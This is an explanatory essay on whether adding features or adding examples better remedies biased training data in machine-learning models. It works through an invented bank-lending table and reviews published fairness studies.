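# Whether Adding Features Rather Than Examples Is the Better Remedy for Biased Training Data

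## Rows, columns and what it means for a dataset to be biased

Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help make decisions about people. Such a model learns patterns from training data, a table of past cases with recorded outcomes, and applies them to new people. When the model's refusals or mistakes fall more heavily on one sex, race or age group than on another, researchers often trace the problem to the table and call the data biased. The usual advice is to collect more data, which can mean adding rows (more people) or columns (more facts about each person). Researchers disagree about which helps the badly treated group more, and some doubt that either helps much.

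### A small loan table

Imagine a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. It has a file on 1,000 past borrowers, 800 of them over 25 years old and 200 of them 25 or younger. Six lines of this invented file look like this:

| Borrower | Age group | Monthly income | Years in current job | Account type | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 25 | $3,400 | 9 | Standard | Yes |
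| 2 | Over 25 | $2,900 | 6 | Standard | Yes |
| 3 | Over 25 | $2,100 | 1 | Standard | No |
| 4 | Over 25 | $2,600 | 4 | Standard | Yes |
| 5 | 25 or under | $1,900 | 1 | Student | Yes |
| 6 | 25 or under | $1,900 | 1 | Student | No |

Each row is an example, the record of one borrower. Income, years in the job and account type are features, the recorded attributes that the model may use. The last column is the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. Training searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features correctly as often as possible. For the four older borrowers, it easily finds the rule that anyone with more than two years in the job repays. The same rule predicts default for both young borrowers, which is wrong for borrower 5.

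Age group is the protected attribute here, the characteristic the bank or its regulator uses to judge whether treatment is unequal. Hiding that column from the model would achieve little, because every student account in these six rows belongs to a young borrower. Account type is therefore a proxy, a feature that partly reveals the protected attribute. Moritz Hardt argued in his 2014 essay *How big data is unfair* that any sufficiently rich set of features typically encodes race and gender in this way, even if the table has no column for them.

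Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how strongly a dataset's other columns act as proxies for a protected attribute by training a model to predict the attribute from them. The score is the probability that the model correctly ranks a random member of one group against a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a widely used dataset of German credit applicants, the score for age group was 0.79. In Adult, a US census dataset that researchers use for predicting income, the score for sex was 0.93. People disagree about whether to reject a useful new column because it is also a proxy.

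### Four things people call biased data

"Biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) describe a classroom exercise with 37 graduate-level students who had all taken a machine-learning class. Teams of students picked an area such as lending or child welfare, described a harm a model might cause there, and proposed causes and remedies. Several teams blamed biased data and recommended more comprehensive data collection. Black and colleagues thought this was correct but unlikely to lead to concrete action. "Biased data" can refer to at least four different conditions, and the bank's file could have several of them at once.

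A dataset can be biased because it has too few rows for one group. The bank has four older borrowers for every young one, and a model generally improves with more examples. *How big data is unfair* adds a condition that people often omit, which is that the shortage hurts only if what the model learns from the majority fails to carry over to the minority. If young and old borrowers repay for the same reasons, the 800 older rows teach the model about the young as well. "Too few" is also ambiguous, because a file can match the population exactly and still hold too few young borrowers to learn from. Ceccon and colleagues measure underrepresentation as the advantaged group's share of the file minus the disadvantaged group's, and suggest judging the result against the make-up of the population. For the bank, with older borrowers as the advantaged group, the figure is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

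A group can also have plenty of rows whose features carry little information about the outcome. Borrowers 5 and 6 are identical in every feature, yet one repaid and the other did not, so no rule based on these columns can predict both outcomes correctly. Years in the current job separates good risks from bad among older borrowers but hardly varies among people who have just started work.

Baumann and Rumberger (2018), in *State of the Art in Fair ML*, illustrate the problem with a model that uses the length and rarity of a name to tell real names from pseudonyms, a task that mattered in 2011, when Facebook and Google+ were banning accounts under invented names. Their example model is 90% accurate overall because it is right about every name in the Western majority and wrong about every name in the southern Indian minority, whose real names tend to be long and rare. The illustration combines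 two problems that need different treatment. A model that knows who belongs to which group can learn to reverse how it interprets a feature that points the opposite way for the minority, but there is nothing to reverse if the feature is uninformative about the minority.

Labels may record past unfair treatment. Suppose the bank's staff wrote off young borrowers after one missed payment but gave older ones three months to catch up. Some young people who paid in full would then be recorded as defaulters, and the model would learn to predict default for others like them. Barocas and Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers in this way. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias more strictly as a systematic mismatch between the recorded label and what it should measure, where the mismatch differs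 from group to group. Suresh and Guttag, in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), give the example of using arrests to measure crime. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so the same amount of crime there produces more arrests. Features can also be measured unevenly across groups.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* holds that label bias cannot be detected from the data alone, because the table contains only the recorded label and not the thing it should have measured. Ceccon and colleagues nonetheless propose a warning sign that needs no outside information: a model has more trouble telling positive cases from negative ones when the disadvantaged group is involved. The sign responds to label bias when they inject it on purpose. In a real dataset it is ambiguous, because features that carry less information about the group would also produce it.

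Finally, groups may differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. In the bank's full file, 600 of the 800 older borrowers repaid (75%), against 100 of the 200 young ones (50%). Real datasets have gaps of this order. Ceccon and colleagues report that 73% of the over-25s in the German credit data count as good risks, against 58% of those aged 25 or under. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. A difference in base rates can be real and still unjust, as when unequal pay produces differences in income. It can also be an artefact of the labels. If 20 of the bank's 100 young "defaulters" actually paid in full, the true base rate for the young is 60%, but no one could tell this from the file.

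### Computing the measures

The bank now tests its trained model on another 1,000 past borrowers with the same make-up. It knows how each of their loans ended, and it counts what the model would have decided:

| | Over 25 | 25 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 540 | 90 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 60 | 10 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 20 | 10 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 180 | 90 |
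| Total | 800 | 200 |

Approval is the favourable decision, and repayment is the outcome that counts as positive. A false negative is a borrower whom the model refuses although he or she repaid. The false negative rate is the share of repayers who meet this fate: 60 of 600 older borrowers and 10 of 100 young ones, or 10% in each group. A false positive is a borrower whom the model approves and who defaulted. The false positive rate is 20 of 200 among the older defaulters and 10 of 100 among the young, again 10% in each group. (Studies that predict something bad, such as reoffending, often make the bad outcome the positive one, and the two terms then swap places.)

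The error gap is the difference between two groups' error rates. One can measure it among all borrowers, only those who repaid, or only those who defaulted. On this test, the model errs on 80 of 800 older borrowers and 20 of 200 young ones, or 10% of each group, so the overall gap is zero. The gaps among those who repaid and among those who defaulted are also zero.

Disparate impact is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other's, regardless of whether those decisions were right. The model approves 560 of 800 older borrowers (70%) and 100 of 200 young ones (50%), so the disparate impact is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. A value of 1 would be parity. The usual minimum of 0.8 comes from the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), under which a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's generally counts as a sign of adverse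 impact. The rule covers hiring, not lending, but researchers apply the number widely. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat anything between 0.8 and its reciprocal, 1.25, as acceptable.

By the error gap, then, the bank's model treats the two groups alike, and by disparate impact it fails. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, show the same thing happening across the main definitions in the field, where a single case can be fair under one and unfair under another. With the bank's numbers the reason is easy to see. Write b for a group's base rate, t for the share of repayers whom the model approves and f for the false positive rate. Then

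approval rate = t × b + f × (1 − b).

If t and f are the same for both groups, the difference between their approval rates is

(t − f) × (difference in base rates) = (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.20,

which is the distance between 70% and 50%. It disappears only if the base rates are equal, or if the model approves defaulters as readily as repayers and is therefore useless. Greater accuracy does not help either. A perfect model would approve exactly the 75% and the 50% who repay, for a disparate impact of 0.67, slightly worse than before.

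The bank could force the ratio to 1. If it kept its decisions about the older group unchanged, it would have to approve 140 of the 200 young borrowers. Only 100 of those 200 repay, so at least 40 approvals would go to people who default. Even at that minimum, the false positive rate would be 40% among the young, against 10% among the old, an error gap of 30 percentage points. The overall error rate for the young would double to 20%.

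Disparate impact doesn't depend on whether predictions are correct, so one can also compute it on the recorded labels before any model exists. Feffer and colleagues did so for 13 datasets and found values from 0.26 to 0.85, with only three above 0.8. The largest dataset, Adult, has 48,842 rows and a value of 0.28.

Error gaps also have a weakness, because they depend on recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose again that 20 of the 100 young recorded defaulters really repaid, this time in the test file, and that the model refused 18 of them, the same 90% as for recorded defaulters in general. The young group then has 120 true repayers, of whom the model refused 28. The group's actual false negative rate is 23%, but the bank's test showed 10% and no gap.

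### The question

Suppose the bank has money for one more purchase and must choose between rows and columns. It could add rows by buying the records of several hundred more young borrowers, with the same columns as before. Or it could add columns by buying the rent payment histories of the 1,000 people already in its file.

How much the bank gains from buying columns depends partly on how many rows it has. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) describes the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of examples a model needs for good predictions rises exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features already allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different kinds of borrower, more than the bank has borrowers, and twenty allow over a million. Most models avoid the worst of this problem by assuming some regularity, for instance that an extra year in the job counts for about the same at every income.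 Still, a column bought for a group with few rows may be partly wasted because the model has too few examples to learn what the column predicts.

Researchers take four positions on whether to fix biased data by adding columns (features) or rows (examples). Some would add columns, because more rows of the same kind repeat the same skew. Others would add rows, especially from the group that the model serves worst, an approach called targeted sampling. Still others would first find out whether the errors come from too small a sample (variance), features that leave the outcome uncertain (noise) or a type of model too simple for the pattern (model bias). And some critics hold that adding either one doesn't remove the bias, because it lies in the labels or in the society that produced them.

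## The case for more features

Those who think the bank should spend its money on more features argue that a model with little information about each person predicts from averages. If its few features mostly reveal which group someone belongs to, these are group averages, and the bank refuses reliable young borrowers because other young borrowers defaulted. More examples with the same features only make the estimates of those averages more precise. A feature that separates reliable young borrowers from unreliable ones lets the model score them differently.

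### From group averages to individuals

Suppose the bank's file contained only one feature, account type, and every young borrower had a student account and every older one a standard account. The model could then produce only two scores. Student accounts would get 0.50, because 100 of the 200 young borrowers repaid, and standard accounts would get 0.75. If the bank approved anyone who scored at least 0.60, it would approve every older applicant and refuse every young one. The false negative rate would be 0% for older borrowers and 100% for young ones, the largest possible gap.

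Adding more young borrowers would not help. If the file had held only 20 of them instead of 200, then in about one sample in four, 12 or more would have repaid by luck, and the model would have approved all young applicants. With 200, the chance that at least 60% repay drops to about 3 in 1,000, and with 2,000 it is practically zero. Extra data from the group that the model serves worst therefore makes it almost certain to reject that group.

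Suppose the bank now buys rent histories. Among young borrowers, 90 of the 100 repayers and 10 of the 100 defaulters have a clean record. Among older borrowers, 540 of the 600 repayers and 20 of the 200 defaulters have one. A young borrower with a clean record has a 90% chance of repaying, and one without has a 10% chance. For older borrowers, the figures are 96% and 25%. In both groups, the bank therefore approves only people with clean records. Its decisions match the test results in the previous section, with false negative and false positive rates of 10% for young and old alike. Adding this one column closes the gap in error rates and raises disparate impact from 0 to 0.71.

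The example works because rent history is as informative about the young as about the old. If most young borrowers lived with their parents and had no rent history, buying the data would help the bank assess older applicants more accurately but not young ones. Dutta and colleagues have a theorem on when a new feature helps the disadvantaged group, but the basic requirement is that the feature must separate good risks from bad within that group.

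### Unfairness as a share of the model's error

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. It connects two kinds of unfairness in a model's scores to the model's mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). One kind is miscalibration within groups, where a group's scores are too high or too low on average. The other is imbalance, where people with the same outcome get higher scores in one group than in the other. If the model is calibrated overall, so that 70% of all the people who score 0.70 do repay, the weighted sum of the two is

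total unfairness = mean squared error × (older borrowers' share of repayers − their share of defaulters).

To prove this, let Y be the outcome, s the score, e = Y − s the error, and G a variable that is 1 for older borrowers and 0 for young ones. Let a be the older share of repayers, b the older share of defaulters, and H the older share among people with the same outcome, so that H = b + (a − b)Y. Overall calibration makes the averages of e and of e × s zero. The average of e × Y therefore equals the average of e², which is the mean squared error, and the average of e × H equals (a − b) times the mean squared error, which is the right-hand side. The average of e × H is also the sum of the average of e × G, which measures miscalibration, and the average of s × (G − H), which measures imbalance.

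At the bank, older borrowers are 600 of the 700 repayers and 200 of the 300 defaulters, so the factor in brackets is 0.857 − 0.667 = 0.19. It depends only on group membership and recorded outcomes, and no new feature can change it. What a feature can change is the squared error:

| Features the model uses | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
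| None (everyone scores 0.70) | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Account type | 0.200 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Rent history | 0.084 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Account type and rent history | 0.082 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

With account type alone, no number of rows will bring the squared error below 0.20. Adding rows helps a model approach the lowest error possible with its columns, while adding a good column lowers that limit. This is probably the best theoretical argument for features. However, a model trained on a small sample may be far above its limit, and adding rows would then do just as well, reducing both squared error and total unfairness.

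The table also shows that the identity does not determine how the total splits between imbalance and miscalibration. Removing account type from the last model barely changes the total but turns all the imbalance into miscalibration. The two parts can even have opposite signs, in which case a small total can conceal two large problems. The identity does not include disparate impact. A perfect model would have zero total unfairness but still have the disparate impact of 0.67 computed earlier.

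*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* reports an experiment in adding columns, using four datasets and four standard types of model: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting. Each model starts with one feature and gains the others in the order the dataset lists them, leaving out the protected attribute. A correction step after training keeps every model calibrated overall. The measured total stayed close to the predicted line for all the datasets and model types, as expected from an algebraic identity. It fell fairly steadily as features were added, while the split between the two parts shifted. The fall is more informative than the close fit because the columns were added in an arbitrary order and nobody had picked them for their fairness. The experiment did not vary the number of rows, so it cannot show whether adding features is better than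 adding examples.

### The most direct comparison

Zhang and Harman (2021) examined how the feature set and the amount of training data each affect a model's fairness in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering. Extending the feature set improved fairness by 38% on average. Extending the training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it further when the feature set was insufficient.

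Accuracy and fairness both rose when features were added. Zhang and Harman stress this because many people in the field expect a trade-off between them. That expectation is reasonable for remedies that push a model away from its most accurate predictions. A new feature instead improves the predictions, and on the accounting above, lower squared error and lower total unfairness go together.

Their result for rows also holds for the one-column bank. With 20 young borrowers, its model treated the young well about a quarter of the time, by chance, but with 200 it almost never did. A larger sample shows the difference between group averages more clearly, so more data can widen the gap if the columns offer nothing better than those averages.

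It is hard to judge how far the 38% carries over to another dataset. The figure is relative, so if it describes a cut in an error gap, a gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 6, which is a substantial gain but well short of parity. It is also an average, so some features may do nothing and others may do harm. The finding about rows concerns larger training sets in general. A bank that bought only young borrowers' records might do better than that finding suggests, provided its columns could tell those borrowers apart.

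### Results that point the other way

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) found no reliable benefit from adding features. It tested large language models on predictions that combine tables with case notes. One model, with 17 billion parameters, received summaries of the notes and the most predictive feature in the table. The experiment then added up to ten more features in order of importance. With only the top table feature, the fairness measures were about as good as with the longer lists, and in some cases slightly better.

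Adding even the top feature to the prompt could make the 17-billion-parameter model's predictions less fair, although it raised accuracy. The audit attributes the loss of fairness to a correlation between that feature and historically unequal access. When summaries of the notes were included, fairness could improve on average while the worst gaps between subgroups kept widening. An average like Zhang and Harman's would not show those gaps.

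This is evidence against the claim that more columns make a model fairer, but it bears less directly on the bank's choice. The 17-billion-parameter model worked "zero-shot", meaning that it had seen no training examples from the task, so it had to rely on general knowledge to interpret each feature. The bank's model would learn from 1,000 past loans how rent history relates to repayment, and could learn this separately for young and old. The audit also used a 70-billion-parameter model that had trained on the task. Emphasising the top feature gained little accuracy and may have disturbed the balance this model had already learned. But because the experiment emphasised an existing feature, it does not show how a trained model would respond to a new one.

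Other researchers try to get more out of the columns they already have. *In search for algorithmic fairness*, from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, describes the institute's method of applying non-linear transformations to existing features to construct a large set of candidates. The method then drops the sensitive ones and selects among the rest for both accuracy and fairness. A bank might, for instance, divide monthly income by years in the job. This widens the table without asking anyone for more information, and it can help a simple model use the information already there. But it adds no new facts, such as a rent history, so borrowers 5 and 6 in the small loan table will remain identical under every transformation.

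Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2025) treat a small feature set as desirable in itself. Their method searches for subsets of the existing columns that do well on fairness, predictive performance and simplicity together, and they evaluated it on 15 fairness datasets. Adding a useful column is compatible with removing a harmful one, since both policies depend more on which columns the model gets than on how many.

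### An argument from thirteen datasets

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM Research, also recommend more features, but they arrived there from a study of something else. They wanted to know how best to combine two families of techniques. One is bias mitigators, programs that adjust a model to make its decisions fairer. They tested eight: three that alter the data before training, four that build fairness into the training, and one that alters the predictions afterwards. The other family is ensembles, which combine several models into one in the hope of more stable results. They used four kinds:

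- Bagging trains models on random subsets of the data.
- Boosting trains models in sequence, each concentrating on its predecessors' mistakes.
- Voting takes the most common answer among models of different types.
- Stacking trains a final model on the outputs of the others.

In tests of the combinations on 13 datasets, mitigators almost always improved disparate impact but lowered the F1 score, a measure of predictive performance from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the positive cases with few false alarms. Ensembles generally made disparate impact more stable across splits of the data, but slightly worse.

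Feffer and colleagues built a guidance diagram from these results. A user indicates whether the dataset has fewer than 8,000 rows and whether its disparate impact is below 0.49, then chooses what to optimise, and the diagram lists three recommended combinations. To produce the recommendations, they kept only the results that ranked in a dataset's top third for both disparate impact and F1, sorted them into four groups according to the answers to those two questions, and averaged within each group.

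They then rebuilt the diagram 13 times, leaving out a different dataset each time, and counted how many recommendations changed. The table below lists those counts with each dataset's properties. The last column is the total number of changes across three goals (average disparate impact, its stability, and F1), each with three recommendations. The protected-attribute column gives the rank of the most predictive protected attribute among all the features a model used, where 1 is the most important.

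| Dataset | Columns | Rows | Rank of protected attribute | Disparate impact | Recommendations changed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedDating | 70 | 8,378 | 24 | 0.853 | 5 |
| Bank (Portuguese marketing) | 51 | 45,211 | 17 | 0.840 | 5 |
| COMPAS Violent (reoffending) | 10 | 3,377 | 4 | 0.822 | 0 |
| Credit-g (German credit) | 58 | 1,000 | 22 | 0.748 | 9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 10 | 5,278 | 5 | 0.687 | 0 |
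| Ricci (firefighter promotion) | 6 | 118 | 6 | 0.498 | 0 |
| MEPS 19 (medical survey) | 138 | 15,830 | 22 | 0.490 | 0 |
| MEPS 20 | 138 | 17,570 | 18 | 0.488 | 3 |
| Nursery (school applications) | 25 | 12,960 | 3 | 0.461 | 0 |
| MEPS 21 | 138 | 15,675 | 10 | 0.451 | 3 |
| TAE (teaching evaluations) | 6 | 151 | 1 | 0.449 | 4 |
| Adult (census income) | 100 | 48,842 | 19 | 0.277 | 0 |
| Titanic (survival) | 37 | 1,309 | 2 | 0.263 | 3 |

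Leaving out Credit-g changed all nine recommendations, and the best recommended disparate impact differed by 0.29. Leaving out Bank changed five. Leaving out Adult or either COMPAS dataset changed nothing.

A dataset influences the diagram if many of its results pass the filter, which happens when the same models can be both fair and accurate on it. Feffer and colleagues observe that most of the influential datasets start with a disparate impact near 0.8 and have protected attributes that rank low as predictors. They conclude that such datasets are "good data", which give a model better predictors than race, sex or age. On this reasoning, the way to improve bad data is to add features that supply better predictors. They also argue on practical grounds that the social causes of a skewed dataset can make suitable examples hard to find, and that usually nobody can say how many would be enough.

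### Whether the argument holds

This is a plausible account of why some datasets influence the diagram, but it is weak evidence for adding columns, because the study kept each dataset's features the same throughout. The leave-one-out test shows what happens to the advice about mitigators and ensembles when a whole dataset is removed, not what would happen to Credit-g with fewer columns or to COMPAS with more.

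The datasets don't offer indirect support for adding features, because those with more columns don't tend to be fairer. COMPAS Violent has 10 columns and a disparate impact of 0.822, while MEPS 21 has 138 columns and a disparate impact of 0.451. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Over all 13 datasets, disparate impact has almost no rank correlation with the number of columns (−0.08) or the number of rows (−0.04).

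Even a strong correlation would have proved little, since the disparate impact in the table describes the recorded labels. Adding a feature doesn't change anyone's label or group, so it can't change that number. A fairer comparison uses the disparate impact of finished models, which Feffer and colleagues report for the combination that an automatic search chose on each dataset, balancing fairness against F1. When values above 1 are replaced with their reciprocals, so that both count as equally far from parity, the rank correlation between disparate impact and the number of columns is −0.44. If anything, the datasets with more columns did worse. With only 13 datasets, however, a correlation weaker than about 0.56 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, and the three MEPS datasets are too similar to count as independent cases.

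The number of columns is a crude measure of how much information a dataset contains. The study counted columns after preprocessing, which splits one recorded attribute into several yes-or-no columns. The Titanic dataset's 37 columns include separate ones for individual lifeboats, and the column for boat 13 was the most important predictor of survival. A table with many columns may contain few distinct facts about each person, and some of those facts may reveal the outcome.

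The claim about protected attributes has a related problem, because an attribute's rank depends partly on how many columns the dataset has. A protected attribute can rank 22nd in Credit-g, which has 58 columns, but no lower than 10th in COMPAS, which has 10. This must explain some of the 0.70 rank correlation between a dataset's width and its protected attribute's rank. Relative to the number of columns, the attribute is less prominent in COMPAS (5th of 10) than in Credit-g (22nd of 58). The ranks also have a correlation of 0.45 with fairness in the labels, which is the best support in the table for the team's reading but could still be due to chance.

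Credit-g and Bank may also be easy to fit fairly because, in both, one outcome is much more common than the other. About 70% of Credit-g's applicants are good risks, so a model that approved everyone, without using any features, would have a disparate impact of exactly 1 and an F1 score of about 0.82. The automatic search reached a disparate impact of 0.99 and an F1 score of 0.85. In Bank, about 88% of clients turned down the offer. A model that predicted this for all of them would score 1 and 0.94 on the same measures, and the search scored 1.00 and 0.94. On these two datasets, a model needs very little information about individuals to be fair and accurate by these measures, so the datasets' influence on the diagram is poor evidence that their columns are especially good.

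Credit-g can also dominate the advice for datasets that do not resemble it. It shares its quarter of the diagram with the two COMPAS datasets and Ricci, and the recommended first choice for F1 is the same for all four. That choice scores 0.84 on Credit-g but 0.0 on both COMPAS datasets, which means that the model correctly identified no positive cases in either.

Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the Adult and Ricci datasets fit the theory badly. Both contain features that predict better than the protected attribute, yet these features don't affect the diagram in either dataset. In Ricci, the model relied entirely on the combined exam score and gave race no weight, but white candidates were still promoted at about twice the rate of the others. The researchers suspect that the strong predictors in these datasets are correlated with the protected attributes, and they advise collecting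 features that are not.

The team's earlier workshop paper, *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* (2022), instead attributed unstable fairness results to a shortage of rows, specifically for underrepresented groups. Both diagnoses can be right, since the earlier one concerns how much fairness varies between samples and the later one concerns how much fairness a dataset permits. However, the team's experiments measured the variation directly but never tested the effect of columns.

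*Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, published in 2023, gives firmer advice than its October 2022 preprint. The preprint says that collecting more data to reduce bias "may take the form of gathering more features", while the published version says it "should be done by gathering more features". Both also say, more cautiously, that improving bad data may involve adding features as well as examples. The dataset properties and leave-one-out results are identical in the two versions, and the published one reports no new experiment on features that would justify the change from "may" to "should".

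## The case for more examples

The opposing view is that the bank should buy the records of more young borrowers. A model trained on 800 older borrowers and 200 young ones has to learn anything peculiar to the young from a small sample. Training also minimises mistakes over the whole file, so the young, who make up only a fifth of it, have less influence on the model. Adding more young borrowers would ease both problems.

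Practitioners who try to fix fairness problems often collect more training data. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who build machine-learning products and surveyed 267. Of the survey respondents, 21% belonged to teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem in a product. Among those, 73% (roughly 41 of 56 people, or 15% of all respondents) said their teams had tried collecting more training data, the most common strategy. The 73% figure measures how popular the remedy is among teams that have tried to fix a problem, but not how often it works.

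Google gives similar advice in *公平性* ("Fairness"), a lesson in its Machine Learning Crash Course last updated in November 2024. Google says that collecting more data is often the most straightforward fix when an audit finds missing, incorrect or skewed data. It adds that new rows probably won't help if they have the same imbalance as the old ones, and that cost or privacy law may rule out collecting more.

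### Why a shortage of rows hurts

Suppose that income and years in the job affect repayment in the same way at every age, but that young people repay somewhat less often than older people with the same income and job history. The model can learn the shared pattern from all 1,000 rows, but it depends on the 200 young borrowers to learn the adjustment for the young. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) works out this case for a linear model. A group's expected squared error is the noise multiplied by about 1 + 1/(the group's rows), plus a part that shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The 1/(the group's rows) term adds 5% of the noise to the error with 20 young borrowers, 0.5% with 200, and 0.25% with 400. The first few dozen rows therefore reduce the error far more than the next few hundred.

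A group's small share can also hurt it in a very large dataset if the model applies one rule to everyone. Suppose 80 older borrowers and 40 young ones have recently changed jobs. Of the older ones, 24 repaid (30%), perhaps because many had lost a better position. Of the young ones, 28 repaid (70%). A model without age as an input estimates a 43% repayment rate for all job-changers (52 of 120) and refuses them all. A dataset ten times as large with the same mix would still give 43%. But if the bank adds 80 more young job-changers who also repay at 70%, the overall rate rises to 54% (108 of 200), and the model approves them all.

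Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove a general version of this. Shifting the training data towards a group raises an applicant's score exactly when members of that group are more likely to have the good outcome than other people with the same features. The drawback in the example is that the bank now approves older job-changers, 70% of whom default.

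A column for age group would have separated the two kinds of job-changer without any new rows. However, Rolf and colleagues found that such a column can increase errors for a group that makes up a very small share of the file, probably because the model has so few rows from which to learn what is specific to that group. The bank then needs more rows from that group before it can use the column.

The best-known success of targeted sampling is in face recognition. After the 2018 study *Gender Shades* found high error rates for some groups, companies collected more images of those groups. According to Rolf and colleagues, this reduced the errors and often raised overall accuracy too.

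### How many rows each group should have

To describe how rows affect a group's error more generally, Rolf and colleagues propose the formula

error in a group ≈ σ² × (the group's rows)^(−p) + τ² × (all rows)^(−q) + δ.

The first term is the part of the error that shrinks only with more rows from the group itself, while the second shrinks with more rows from any group. The exponents p and q set how quickly each part shrinks, and δ is the error that remains however many rows there are. The next section covers this limit.

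They use this to derive the mix of groups that minimises error over the whole population for a fixed total number of rows. At that mix, moving one row from one group to another does not reduce the error. If p is the same for all groups, each group's share of the rows is then proportional to (its share of the population × σ²) raised to the power 1/(p + 1).

If p = 1, σ² is equal for the bank's two groups, and a fifth of its applicants are young, then the young should make up √0.2 / (√0.2 + √0.8), or one-third, of the file. Buying records of 200 more young borrowers would achieve this by giving the bank 400 out of 1,200. If σ² were four times as large for the young, their best share would be half. These shares minimise the bank's overall error, so even a lender with no interest in fairness would have a reason to oversample the young.

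The recommendation weakens as p gets smaller, and in tabular data p can be very small. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets by training models on many different mixes. For animal pictures in an image dataset, p was 0.47, so doubling the group's rows would cut the first term by 28%. For women in the Adult income data, p was 0.018, and doubling would cut it by about 1%. In all three non-image datasets (Adult, online student records and book reviews), the total number of rows mattered more than the number from the group. The estimates are unstable, and the team warns against reading them too literally, but they give the bank little reason to expect much from adding a second thousand rows for a group.

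The bank might be able to use a pilot sample to estimate how many young borrowers it needs. Rolf and colleagues tested this approach with book reviews from two genres. They fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre, used it to choose the mix for a larger sample, and repeated this ten times. On average, the chosen mix gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than equal shares or population shares did, without raising the overall error. But individual pilots were unreliable. For a new sample of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

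### An algorithm for choosing rows

Sampling by group treats all young borrowers as equally useful. Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2021), in *Fair Active Learning*, choose rows one person at a time. They assume that the features are already on file but that each label costs money. A lender might have thousands of old applications and have to pay an investigator to find out whether each loan was repaid. The algorithm starts with six labelled people and proceeds as follows:

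1. Train a model on the people labelled so far.
2. For each unlabelled person, measure how uncertain the model is about the outcome.
3. Pretend that this person repaid, retrain the model and measure its unfairness. Do the same on the assumption of a default.
4. Average the two results, weighted by the current model's probabilities for repayment and default.
5. Choose the person with the highest value of α × uncertainty + (1 − α) × expected fall in unfairness, where α runs from 0 (only fairness counts) to 1 (only accuracy counts).
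6. Pay for that person's real label, add the row and start again, until the money runs out.

Suppose the current gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points, and a candidate has a 60% chance of having repaid. If the gap would fall to 10 points if the candidate repaid and rise to 20 if they defaulted, the expected gap is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points, 1 point below the current gap.

Retraining twice for every candidate is slow, so a second version first shortlists the people the model is most uncertain about and then tests only those for fairness. A third version also adds a second copy of any row whose real label turns out to reduce unfairness.

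Anahideh and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and Adult with a budget of 200 labels and 30 random splits of each dataset. Choosing examples to label at random or by uncertainty alone left the model about equally unfair, even when the classifier had a fairness constraint. The new method reduced unfairness substantially at similar accuracy, and the version with duplicates did best.

This is good evidence that which rows one collects can matter more than how many. But the main tests measured unfairness by how much a decision reveals about a person's race or sex, so equal approval rates counted for more than equal error rates. A duplicate adds no new facts about anyone, so the success of the third version suggests that part of the benefit comes from giving some people more weight.

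### When more rows make little difference

Ceccon and colleagues did the reverse, deleting rows from the disadvantaged group and testing on intact data. With all the women in Adult's training data, the gap between men and women in false negative rates was 8 percentage points. It was 9 points with 80% of the women removed, and reached 21 only when all of them were. In COMPAS the gap hardly changed (17 points with every Black defendant included, 16 with none), and in Folktables, a set of census data, it stayed at 5. For these simple models, multiplying a group's rows by five made almost no difference to the gap. Most of what the models learned from the majority seems to have applied to the minority too.

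The group a model serves worst does not necessarily gain most from extra examples. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used images and online comments, not tables, and varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten while holding the total constant. For some groups the share made no difference, while for others accuracy rose by up to about 14 percentage points over the full range. Groups that were scarce in the original data, or that the original model served badly, did not reliably gain more. The gain correlated instead with how far apart the groups lay in the model's internal representation of the data. If the model already processes two groups in much the same way, examples from one can substitute for examples from the other.

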